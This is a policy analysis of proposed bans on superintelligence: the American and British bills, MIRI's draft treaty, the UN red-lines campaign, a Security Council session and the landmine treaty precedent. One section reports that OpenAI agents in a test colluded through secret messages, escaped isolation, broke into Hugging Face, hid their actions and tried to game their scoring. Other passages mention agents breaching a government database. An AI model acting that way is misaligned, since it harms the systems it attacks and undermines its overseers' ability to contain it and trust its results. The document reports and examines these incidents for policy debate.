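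OpenAI happened to release a model called Astra on the same day. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that equals people at most intellectual work. Astra is a convenient test case because it matches people at a great many tasks but has no prospect of seizing power.

MIRI's legal definition would not cover Astra, because the model could not plan and execute the destruction of humanity. People could keep using Astra under MIRI's treaty, but the treaty's limits on training would stop OpenAI from building a much larger successor.

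The British bill, whose test is whether a system could seriously damage national security, probably would not cover it either, but a prosecutor would have a stronger case under the bill. OpenAI's agents had already broken into a real company's computers that summer. If a model could do the same to a ministry and paralyse it, lawyers could argue that the model had subverted the government, even if it could never govern.

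Only the American summary might cover Astra as it stands. If Brockman was right, the model matches people across a broad range of tasks, and the summary's first test does not require a model to be dangerous. If so, OpenAI could not legally deploy Astra, and the department would have to supervise its destruction.

The sponsors may have seen the problem, because reports on the 23 September text describe a higher threshold. Stan paraphrases it as a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), also uses "exceeds" and does not mention matching human performance. A model that only equalled people would fall outside this version of the definition.

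The word "exceeds" still does not specify which people the model must outperform. Astra can answer questions on far more academic subjects than an average adult, and faster, but the best specialist in a field might still find serious faults in its work. The Future of Life Institute avoided this ambiguity in its *Statement on Superintelligence* by specifying a system that outperforms "all humans". A court applying the American bill might have to choose a comparison group during a criminal trial, and American judges can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

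| Text | What counts as superintelligence | Would it cover Astra? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | No |
| British bill | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or getting round the state's main institutions | Probably not, but a prosecutor could try |
| American bill, summary of 3 September | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Quite possibly |
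| American bill, as reported from 23 September | AI that exceeds people in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Depends on which people |

A separate provision on warning signs could cover existing models even if the main definition did not. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. Current models can deceive people. Stan describes the provision more mildly, with self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If regulators only watched such models, companies could keep selling them. The summary's wording suggests a rule between these two, which would let a company keep a model once it had removed the dangerous ability under supervision. But developers do not know how to reliably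 remove a tendency to deceive, so a strict department could keep a model off the market for years.

The libertarian magazine Reason's main criticism of the bill is that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the forbidden traits (*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI*, 2026). In the bill's announcement, Casar said that there were already AI models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", and then that Congress should immediately ban systems too powerful to control. Together, these remarks amount to a call to ban some existing products. He has since told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

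The sponsors could fix much of this by comparing AI with the best human experts and dropping any test that a harmless model could meet. These changes would remove little protection, because the pause would still cover the largest training runs and the second test would still cover a system that could overpower a government.

### From a public statement to a bill

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 drew unusually mixed support for a ban. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. They asked for a prohibition that could end given scientific consensus and public support, whereas Sanders and Casar's ban would be permanent unless a later Congress repealed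 it.

Sanders first used the statement in a bill about data centers, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The findings meant to justify the law quote the statement's two conditions almost in full. Sanders wrote the bill in March and introduced it on the 25th, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, 2026). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June, and the House sent it to two committees (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

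The moratorium would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress had passed a series of laws. These would have to make the federal government review AI products before release and ensure they did not threaten "the future of humanity". They would also have to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, stop data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, and let local communities reject them. New data centres would have to create union jobs and receive no subsidies. Even then, the moratorium would continue until one of the new laws expressly ended it.

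The bill also contains a crude substitute for a treaty, a ban on US exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training and running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Governments that wanted American chips would have a strong reason to regulate. But their laws would have to cover a list of subjects including safety, union jobs and local consent, and probably no country has laws on all of them. At first, the rule would therefore work much like a general export ban, which would encourage other countries to make their own chips.

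Sanders had thus become concerned about superintelligence partly through his older concerns about jobs and concentrated wealth. In June he proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public wealth fund. By then he was also asking for a treaty. He had brought American and Chinese scientists together at the Capitol, where he said they warned that the world was "woefully unprepared" for uncontrolled AI development. In May, before planned talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, his Senate office issued the *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which urged the two leaders to make progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence. It also urged them to let top scientists share technical information and work out "redlines" for dangerous AI behaviour. When Sanders announced his bill in September, Axios called him the first prominent American politician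 to seek an outright ban, but he had already asked for an international one four months earlier.

ControlAI was meanwhile using much the same approach in Congress as it had in Parliament. Since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 90 congressional offices, or about one in six of the 535 voting members' offices. Some of these briefings may have reached only staff, and the group had to start again with people who had never heard of its British pledge. Its influence on this bill is hard to see. ControlAI wrote the text that Alex Sobel introduced in Britain, but Sanders and Casar credit no campaign group in their announcement or summary. The briefings may have made other members more willing to listen, but this would become clear only when the bill needed their votes.

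### The break-in at Hugging Face

The sponsors base much of their public case on an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on cybersecurity problems. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but more than 1,000 of them found a way to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. Sanders's Senate office says that the agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, including one that read "We should obey collective", and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

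METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Axios reported that the agents were looking for answers to their assignment, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test, a slightly different kind of cheating. The agents also tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it went against their instructions.

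The announcement says that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged their AI "escaping human control". This overstates what Anthropic reported. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

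The July incident is good evidence for outside supervision. A company that takes almost two weeks to notice what its agents have done cannot expect the public to rely on its internal checks. The incident is weaker evidence for a permanent ban, since the agents were only trying to get a better score and had no plan to overpower anyone. Advocates can fairly respond that a company that failed to contain these agents would be even less likely to contain a superintelligence. Someone who thinks companies could learn from such failures would want the pause and the safety rules but might see no need for the ban.

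Other legislators drew narrower conclusions. On 10 August, Casar and 18 other members asked the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, according to *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), from Casar's House office. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill to monitor how capable frontier systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own, including systems that companies use internally and have not released. Whitesides's House office announced it in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The British bill would ban such automated research, while Whitesides and Harrigan would first find out how far it has gone.

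### Objections and replies

Daniel Castro criticized the ban on the day Sanders and Casar announced it. He is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. In ITIF's statement (2026), he argued that the benefits of AI are already tangible while many of the worst risks "remain speculative", and that a ban would hold back medicine and science and keep prices higher for American families. He wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

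Sanders answered the charge of speculation by saying that company leaders admit they do not fully understand their own systems. He told reporters it was irresponsible to let them make the products more advanced in the meantime. The objection that a pause would sacrifice benefits is harder to dismiss. Existing models would remain useful, provided the definition left them legal, but a pause would delay any discovery that needed a better model. Whether the delay is worth it depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and the sponsors do not give a figure.

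Castro's other objection was that China would not stop just because the United States did, so the bill would give it a strategic advantage. Sanders replied that the two countries would have to cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did on nuclear weapons. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar drew the same parallel and said there was still time to put the rules into effect.

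The comparison with Reagan is weaker than it sounds because he did not disarm before negotiating, while the American pause would start immediately, whatever China did. MIRI estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might need only about six months to catch up. A new department could easily take longer than that to open and write its rules. Sanders's March bill cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to slowing down, but both had said they would do so if others did too.

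Casar acknowledged that people in the industry objected to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. He replied, Roll Call reported, that letting companies set voluntary limits according to their own appetite for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for binding rules, but it does not address what happens if only one country has them. The better argument for acting first is that American officials could hardly persuade China to accept a ban while American companies raced ahead. A pause that lapsed unless China joined within a few months would keep most of that diplomatic advantage at less risk, though neither sponsor has proposed one.

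Some people who share the sponsors' fears wanted less drastic measures. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, said that the sponsors deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had already called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards", which is much less than a ban.

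### Who supports it

Several employees of the leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who does safety research at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly and objected to gambling on it. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, told the sponsors that the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. They know the technology well and are taking some professional risk, but they do not speak for their employers, and a handful of signatures is little evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

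The campaign also has support on the right, though it is looser. In mid-September Sanders spoke at a Washington conference on AI legislation that Bannon and other Republicans also attended. He and Bannon had already agreed in opposing data centres, and Bannon had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*. None of this is an endorsement of the bill, which would create a new cabinet department, something few conservatives like. The bill would need votes from Republican legislators, but both of its sponsors come from the left, and Bannon has no vote in Congress.

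The White House opposes the bill, which would forbid American companies to pursue superintelligence. On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar published the text, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that he would call the technology "superintelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake, and that whoever won superintelligence would win outright. Sanders said that Trump had little understanding of the issue and was mainly worried about the economic effects of a slowdown.

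Public opinion is more favorable. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities in both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data discusses in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

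Neither question was about a permanent ban, a new department or prison sentences, and a person can want AI to slow down without wanting any of these. People also worry about AI for reasons other than losing control of it. Cappelletti cites an AP-NORC survey in which 53% of respondents were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. This concern probably adds more support for Sanders's moratorium on data centres than for his ban.

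### After the midterm elections

Sanders wanted the bill to influence the elections. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). Many candidates did talk about AI, but mostly about other aspects of it. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres.

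In September, the Associated Press described the bill as unlikely to pass, partly because Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won both houses by wide margins in November and will take control in January 2027. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the AI policy publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also noted that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and groups favouring safety had done well, and it thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

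The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the moratorium bill will both expire with the current Congress at the start of January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Democratic leaders would first have to decide to support a ban, which so far is the position of the party's progressive wing. Potential presidential candidates have been more cautious. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, for example, signed an order in September to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

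If the bill did pass, Trump could veto it, and he is due to remain president until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everybody votes. Democrats would almost certainly need many Republicans to defy a president of their own party over a technology he has described as the key to beating China. The Hugging Face break-in did not produce a majority even for modest rules, though another disaster on that scale, or a much worse one, might persuade some Republicans.

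Supporters of a ban have a better chance of getting hearings, which do not need the president's signature. The August letter from Casar and his colleagues depended on a Republican Speaker. From January, Democratic committee chairs can themselves invite the heads of the AI companies and subpoena those who refuse to come.

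## Appeals at the United Nations

At the United Nations, campaigners can address almost every government at once, whereas a ban passed by Parliament or Congress would bind only one country. Their best-known UN appeal is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced it on 22 September 2025 at a high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI systems must never do or be used for.

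### What the red lines campaign asks for

Three organisations launched the campaign: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the first day, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The signatories included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Daron Acemoglu, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed.

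The statement they signed warns that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities, and lists dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. It calls for red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

The statement does not name the red lines. The campaign's website lists ten examples but says the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", because scientists and diplomats will have to define them together. Six restrict how people use AI. They would forbid, for instance, letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance, or passing it off as human. The other four restrict the systems themselves, such as those that could help somebody make weapons of mass destruction or could copy themselves without permission.

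The campaign is also vague about what kind of agreement it wants. Its launch announcement warned of the dangers of lacking "binding international rules". But *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that invites readers to join the campaign, describes the goal as a "political agreement", which normally means a promise with no legal force. The campaign's website suggests that by the end of 2026 the General Assembly could pass a resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of ministers could launch talks on a treaty. Either would be an achievement, but negotiations would only be starting at the time the statement calls for the red lines to be in operation.

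### Whether the breadth cost the campaign a clear demand

None of the ten examples is a ban on superintelligence. The closest is what the campaign calls the termination principle, which would forbid developing any system that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of it. Treaty advocates think this amounts to a ban, but a company that believed it could shut its systems down could accept the principle and keep developing them. Another example covers systems that significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", and a developer might comply by authorising each improvement.

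This openness probably helped the campaign recruit people who would not have signed a ban. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. PauseAI signed, and so did Z.ai, a Chinese company that develops the kind of models PauseAI wants to stop. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, also signed. Few documents about the dangers of AI have support from the United States, China and people inside AI companies.

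Famous scientists did not need a vague text, since Hinton and Bengio also signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition a month later. The broad wording was more useful for reaching company employees, Chinese institutions and former politicians, who are closer to the people a treaty would have to bind.

But a government could agree with the whole statement and then act on only the easiest items. The United States and China had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have endorsed a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance by AI. If ministers turned these into a treaty and added a ban on AI-generated images of child abuse, they could fairly say they had drawn international red lines, even though nobody would have had to stop developing anything.

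The demand could also be far stricter than some signatories expect. The article on the OECD site argues that developers should have to prove in advance, with high confidence, that a system will never cross a red line, even when a user tries to trick it. It compares this to the rules for nuclear power plants, whose operators must show an extremely low chance of failure before they start the plant. It concludes that the makers of today's language models could not offer such proof, or at least that "probably they cannot." One of its examples of a red line is that an AI system must never claim to be a real person. If regulators enforced that rule to the same standard, companies might have to withdraw every chatbot on the market.

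The companies have a much looser idea of red lines. The campaign cites the companies' safety frameworks as early versions of red lines, and these frameworks let a company continue once it judges its safeguards adequate. The signatories therefore agree on a phrase that could mean anything from OpenAI's current practice to a halt. ControlAI's British pledge also asked for less than the campaigners wanted, but it did contain one request that a minister could grant or refuse.

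The organisers could reply that each item on a published list would have lost them the support of different governments. The history of the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, which they cite as proof that countries can agree on limits to a technology, partly supports them. In 2001, France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against cloning human beings, a practice almost every government opposed. Other countries wanted to ban cloning for medical research as well, and the talks stalled. The General Assembly eventually adopted a non-binding declaration, which only 84 countries voted for. The proposal lost its wide support when it was broadened, which should worry a campaign whose examples include chatbots, killer robots and engineered pandemics.

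### The deadline

The campaign chose 2026 because of forecasts about AI. It cites a survey of experts whose median forecast was that AI systems might be able to copy themselves and spread across the internet by 2027. The campaign offers no comparable estimate of how long governments need to negotiate, but its website outlined stages toward an agreement, most of which have now passed.

| What the campaign suggested | What had happened by early December 2026 |
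|---|---|
| A coalition of willing countries takes up red lines in groups such as the G7 and G20 | 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI |
| The New Delhi summit endorses some initial red lines | Governments endorsed voluntary measures |
| UN talks in Geneva in July produce a clear list | In September the UN's human rights chief was still asking governments to agree on red lines |
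| The General Assembly invites treaty negotiations, or ministers launch them | Neither |

By the middle of 2026 the organisers had talked to diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in five countries. They report that participants in every workshop identified the same six dangers: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. This is encouraging, but people who attend a workshop on red lines tend to support the idea already, and agreeing on dangers is much easier than agreeing on rules. The organisers also count JD Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris or with anything the American government has told the UN since.

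The 21 countries came closest to what the campaign wanted. They published their statement on 22 September 2026, exactly a year after the red lines launch. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the signatories included the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore. They wanted companies to test models before release and give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI crossed agreed thresholds.

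A threshold checked by inspectors is close to a red line, but under this proposal crossing it would lead to a meeting. The signatories asked others only to "consider" the body and did not offer to start negotiating it themselves. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he wanted the oversight to keep humanity in control of the technology. A framework could be much weaker than a set of prohibitions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December,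 so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

The Barbados summit also showed that many poorer countries want an AI agreement to include help with computing power. Participants backed an initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but they also wanted rich governments, companies and charities to help pay for shared regional pools of AI chips. The two aims are compatible, since inspectors could watch a few regional centres more easily than many scattered ones. But a treaty that only limited computing would probably struggle to win these countries' votes.

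### What the UN can and cannot do

Each of the General Assembly's 193 members has one vote, and none has a veto. The Assembly can recommend almost anything to its members and can open treaty negotiations. Governments have used it to negotiate treaties without the great powers. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it, so the Assembly could produce a ban on superintelligence that applied to neither the United States nor China.

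All UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. A decision needs nine votes out of 15 and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, France or Britain. The Council usually deals with particular conflicts but has occasionally made rules for the whole world. In 2004 it adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to outlaw attempts by terrorists and other private groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

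AI companies are private too, so the Council could in theory use the same method to require every government to forbid them from building superintelligence. It would first have to decide that such work threatened international peace. No parliament would need to ratify the decision, and countries could not opt out. This would be the quickest legal route to a worldwide ban, but any permanent member could veto it. The 2004 resolution passed unanimously, partly because it did not affect the permanent members' own arsenals. A resolution on superintelligence, however, would restrict companies that the American government regards as a national asset.

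Putting a subject on the agenda is much easier, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and the country holding it can usually arrange a meeting on a subject it cares about.

Other parts of the UN have less power. UNRIC's *The artificial intelligence we want* describes its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which inform governments but do not negotiate. Volker Türk, the human rights chief, can only persuade. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that in September he asked for red lines and independent checks on AI safety, and promised to write to AI companies. He directed his request to the governments that host those companies and to other governments in their supply chains. These are far fewer than the UN's full membership, and they include most of the countries whose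 consent a ban would need.

### The Security Council session of September 2026

France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene a meeting on 23 September 2026 about the risks of frontier AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility that people could lose control of them. France argued that the subject fell within the Council's remit because AI makes dangerous expertise in biology, chemistry and hacking easier to get. The meeting was a briefing, in which members listened to speakers and made statements.

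Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, spoke first and told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). Three company heads followed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into that July.

Altman and Amodei described the danger much as treaty advocates do, but their requests were more modest. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, and Amodei thought that AI, if managed badly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman wanted international standards, "accurate and speedy" reports of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share those reports, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Amodei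 asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing them.

Neither man asked for a halt. Both said their companies would slow down if they saw a threat, which leaves the decision with the companies. ABC News pointed out that both companies had released new models in the week or so since the men first called for developers to "pace the frontier". Common standards would also benefit the companies commercially, because their competitors would have to bear the same costs. The requests may still be sincere, and incident reports would help any future inspectors. But advocates who quote the two men on extinction should not imply that they endorsed a prohibition.

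Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, gave them the warmest reception. He told the Council that the companies were saying preventing disaster could not be left to them, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to seek a single set of global standards through Britain's presidency of the G20. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, compared AI to atomic energy and said the international community had to regulate it.

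Michael Kratsios refused on behalf of the United States. He said that worries about control of AI did not justify a pause or new international structures to hold the technology back (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). He also warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Donald Trump had rejected global regulation of AI at the General Assembly the day before, saying "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in" (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

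This was settled American policy. Kratsios had told the Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (2025)), and he repeated the point in New Delhi. In June 2026 another American official, Jacob Helberg, offered other governments "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning partnerships among free-market economies (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The break-in at Hugging Face a month later did not change the American position at the UN.

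China was more supportive of the UN but hardly closer to backing a ban. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and hoped for a widely accepted global framework soon, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also called for better regulation, emergency responses and cross-border cooperation. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework.

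Fu combined this with two demands that would make a ban harder to enforce. He encouraged countries to release AI models openly, after which the models could not be recalled. He also condemned exclusive technology blocs and insisted that every country be free to choose its own AI products. He was probably thinking of American restrictions on chip exports. MIRI's draft treaty would also restrict chip sales, though China might object less to a bloc it helped run.

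Russia, which also has a veto, wanted people to keep control of AI but thought each country should decide how, as Shang and Tan (2026) reported in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. A binding resolution would have had no chance because the five permanent members disagreed: two favoured international rules, China favoured a UN framework on its own terms, Russia preferred national rules, and the United States opposed international rules altogether.

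Campaigners welcomed the week's speeches but wanted more. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, which he heads, Aguirre (2026) called in *Statement* for every country to license AI systems, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, and bar companies from its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. He did not mention a treaty, and a government could start on all four measures at home without waiting for the Security Council.

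### Whether campaigners brought the session about

There is no direct evidence that the appeals led the Security Council to meet on AI, and the Council had other reasons to do so. By 2026 it was starting to hold such meetings regularly. The first was in July 2023, when Britain had the presidency (ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*), and Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) records another in December 2024. South Korea convened a third, which Bengio also briefed, on 24 September 2025, two days after the red lines launch and too soon for the campaign to have caused it.

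The Center on International Cooperation attributes the new focus on safety to recent break-ins by AI agents at Hugging Face and in government systems, and to calls from people in the industry for a slower pace. On the day of the session, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Other governments were alarmed too. In that year's general debate, 128 of the 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

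The campaigners had opportunities to influence France. CeSIA is based in Paris, and the campaign took part in a conference at the university Sciences Po that carried the label of France's G7 presidency. Bengio signed the call and then spoke to the Council, but as co-chair of the scientific panel, and France would have had good reason to invite him anyway. The other speakers France chose all came from companies.

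The list of countries behind the joint statement of 22 September does not support the campaign's case much either. Of the countries whose representatives had attended the campaign's workshops, Canada and Singapore signed, but Britain, India and Japan did not. Türk may have taken the phrase "red lines" from campaigners, but his use of it is also weak evidence, because scientists and companies had been using it for years. The papers that French officials wrote while preparing the session would be a better source, especially any that discussed whom to invite and why.

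### Autonomous weapons as a measure of pace

One of the campaign's ten red lines covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. These weapons have been on UN diplomats' agenda since 2013, when governments agreed to discuss them under a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Guterres asked for a binding ban by 2026 and repeated the request in the Security Council in 2025 (CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*).

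In September 2026 ministers and UN officials met in New York and called for negotiations on a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons to begin that November. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists six governments, the Red Cross and the institute among the sponsors. On 21 November in Geneva, governments gave experts two years to draw up rules but did not decide whether the rules would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

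Drafting therefore began 13 years after the first decision to hold talks, and the experts will finish a text in late 2028 if they keep to their timetable. At that pace, an AI treaty that began with the red lines call in September 2025 would have a draft in 2040. This process is too slow for treaty advocates who expect superintelligence within a few years.

Advocates of an AI treaty could argue that the comparison with autonomous weapons is unfair. Armies want those weapons and some already use them, whereas no government gains from an AI that escapes everybody's control. The weapons talks in Geneva also ran by consensus, so a few reluctant countries could hold up all the others, even after 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject in December 2024 and only three voted against.

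In other ways the weapons campaign had the easier task, because it had a narrower subject, an official forum from the start and more than a decade of organised pressure. It could also cite victims. In AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), Kentaro Toyama of the University of Michigan describes a Russian drone that had apparently chosen its own target the previous month and killed three Ukrainians. Three months after those deaths, governments still could not agree to make the rules binding.

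A majority in the General Assembly could open negotiations on a superintelligence treaty in 2027 over American objections, without going through a forum that works by consensus. But the United States could then stay away, and the treaty would not bind the country where most leading developers are based.

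## What earlier treaty campaigns achieved

Governments have banned weapons over the objections of great powers before. A 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel landmines, and a 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons. The campaigners behind them used draft texts, pledges and appeals to the UN, much as advocates of an AI treaty do now. In the 1980s, Americans who wanted to freeze the nuclear arms race instead tried to change the policy of their own government, which would then have to reach a deal with the Soviet Union.

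### The landmine ban

An anti-personnel mine can explode underfoot decades after soldiers lay it. In 1992 six aid and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines to seek a complete ban. Governments discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which states also discuss autonomous weapons. As Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains, the talks on mines required every state's agreement, and the heaviest users would not agree to a ban. The talks ended in 1996 with modest new limits.

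That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa. At the end he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Austria wrote the first draft, and diplomats completed it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that let a two-thirds majority overrule the rest. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and the other delegations refused. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, without the United States, Russia or China. Although the UN's own forum had failed to produce the treaty, 106 states had by then sponsored a draft General Assembly resolution inviting all states to join it, according to a press release from the United Nations (1997).

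The Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the campaigners the Peace Prize that year and called the treaty "to a considerable extent a result of their important work". They had made governments care about the victims, but they had presented much the same evidence to the UN talks with little result. In Ottawa they also had a government willing to offer a venue, a deadline and a way round the veto.

The landmine ban has led many of its members to destroy their stockpiles. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey, reports that 94 countries have finished, destroying more than 55 million mines in all. According to Amnesty International USA, 41 of the more than 50 countries that once made these mines had stopped by 2020. Landmine Monitor lists 12 possible producers outside the treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea are believed to be actively making or developing them.

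The treaty's influence on countries that never signed it is harder to judge. Amnesty says the United States has not used the mines since 1991, apart from a single munition in 2002, and that it stopped exporting them in 1992 and making them in 1997. Congress passed the export moratorium in 1992 on the initiative of Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat from Vermont, and other countries followed with their own. Campaigners often present the American record as proof that a ban can restrain countries that never sign it. The treaty may have helped to keep American policy in place, but it cannot have started it, because the United States had stopped using and exporting mines years before the Ottawa treaty existed.

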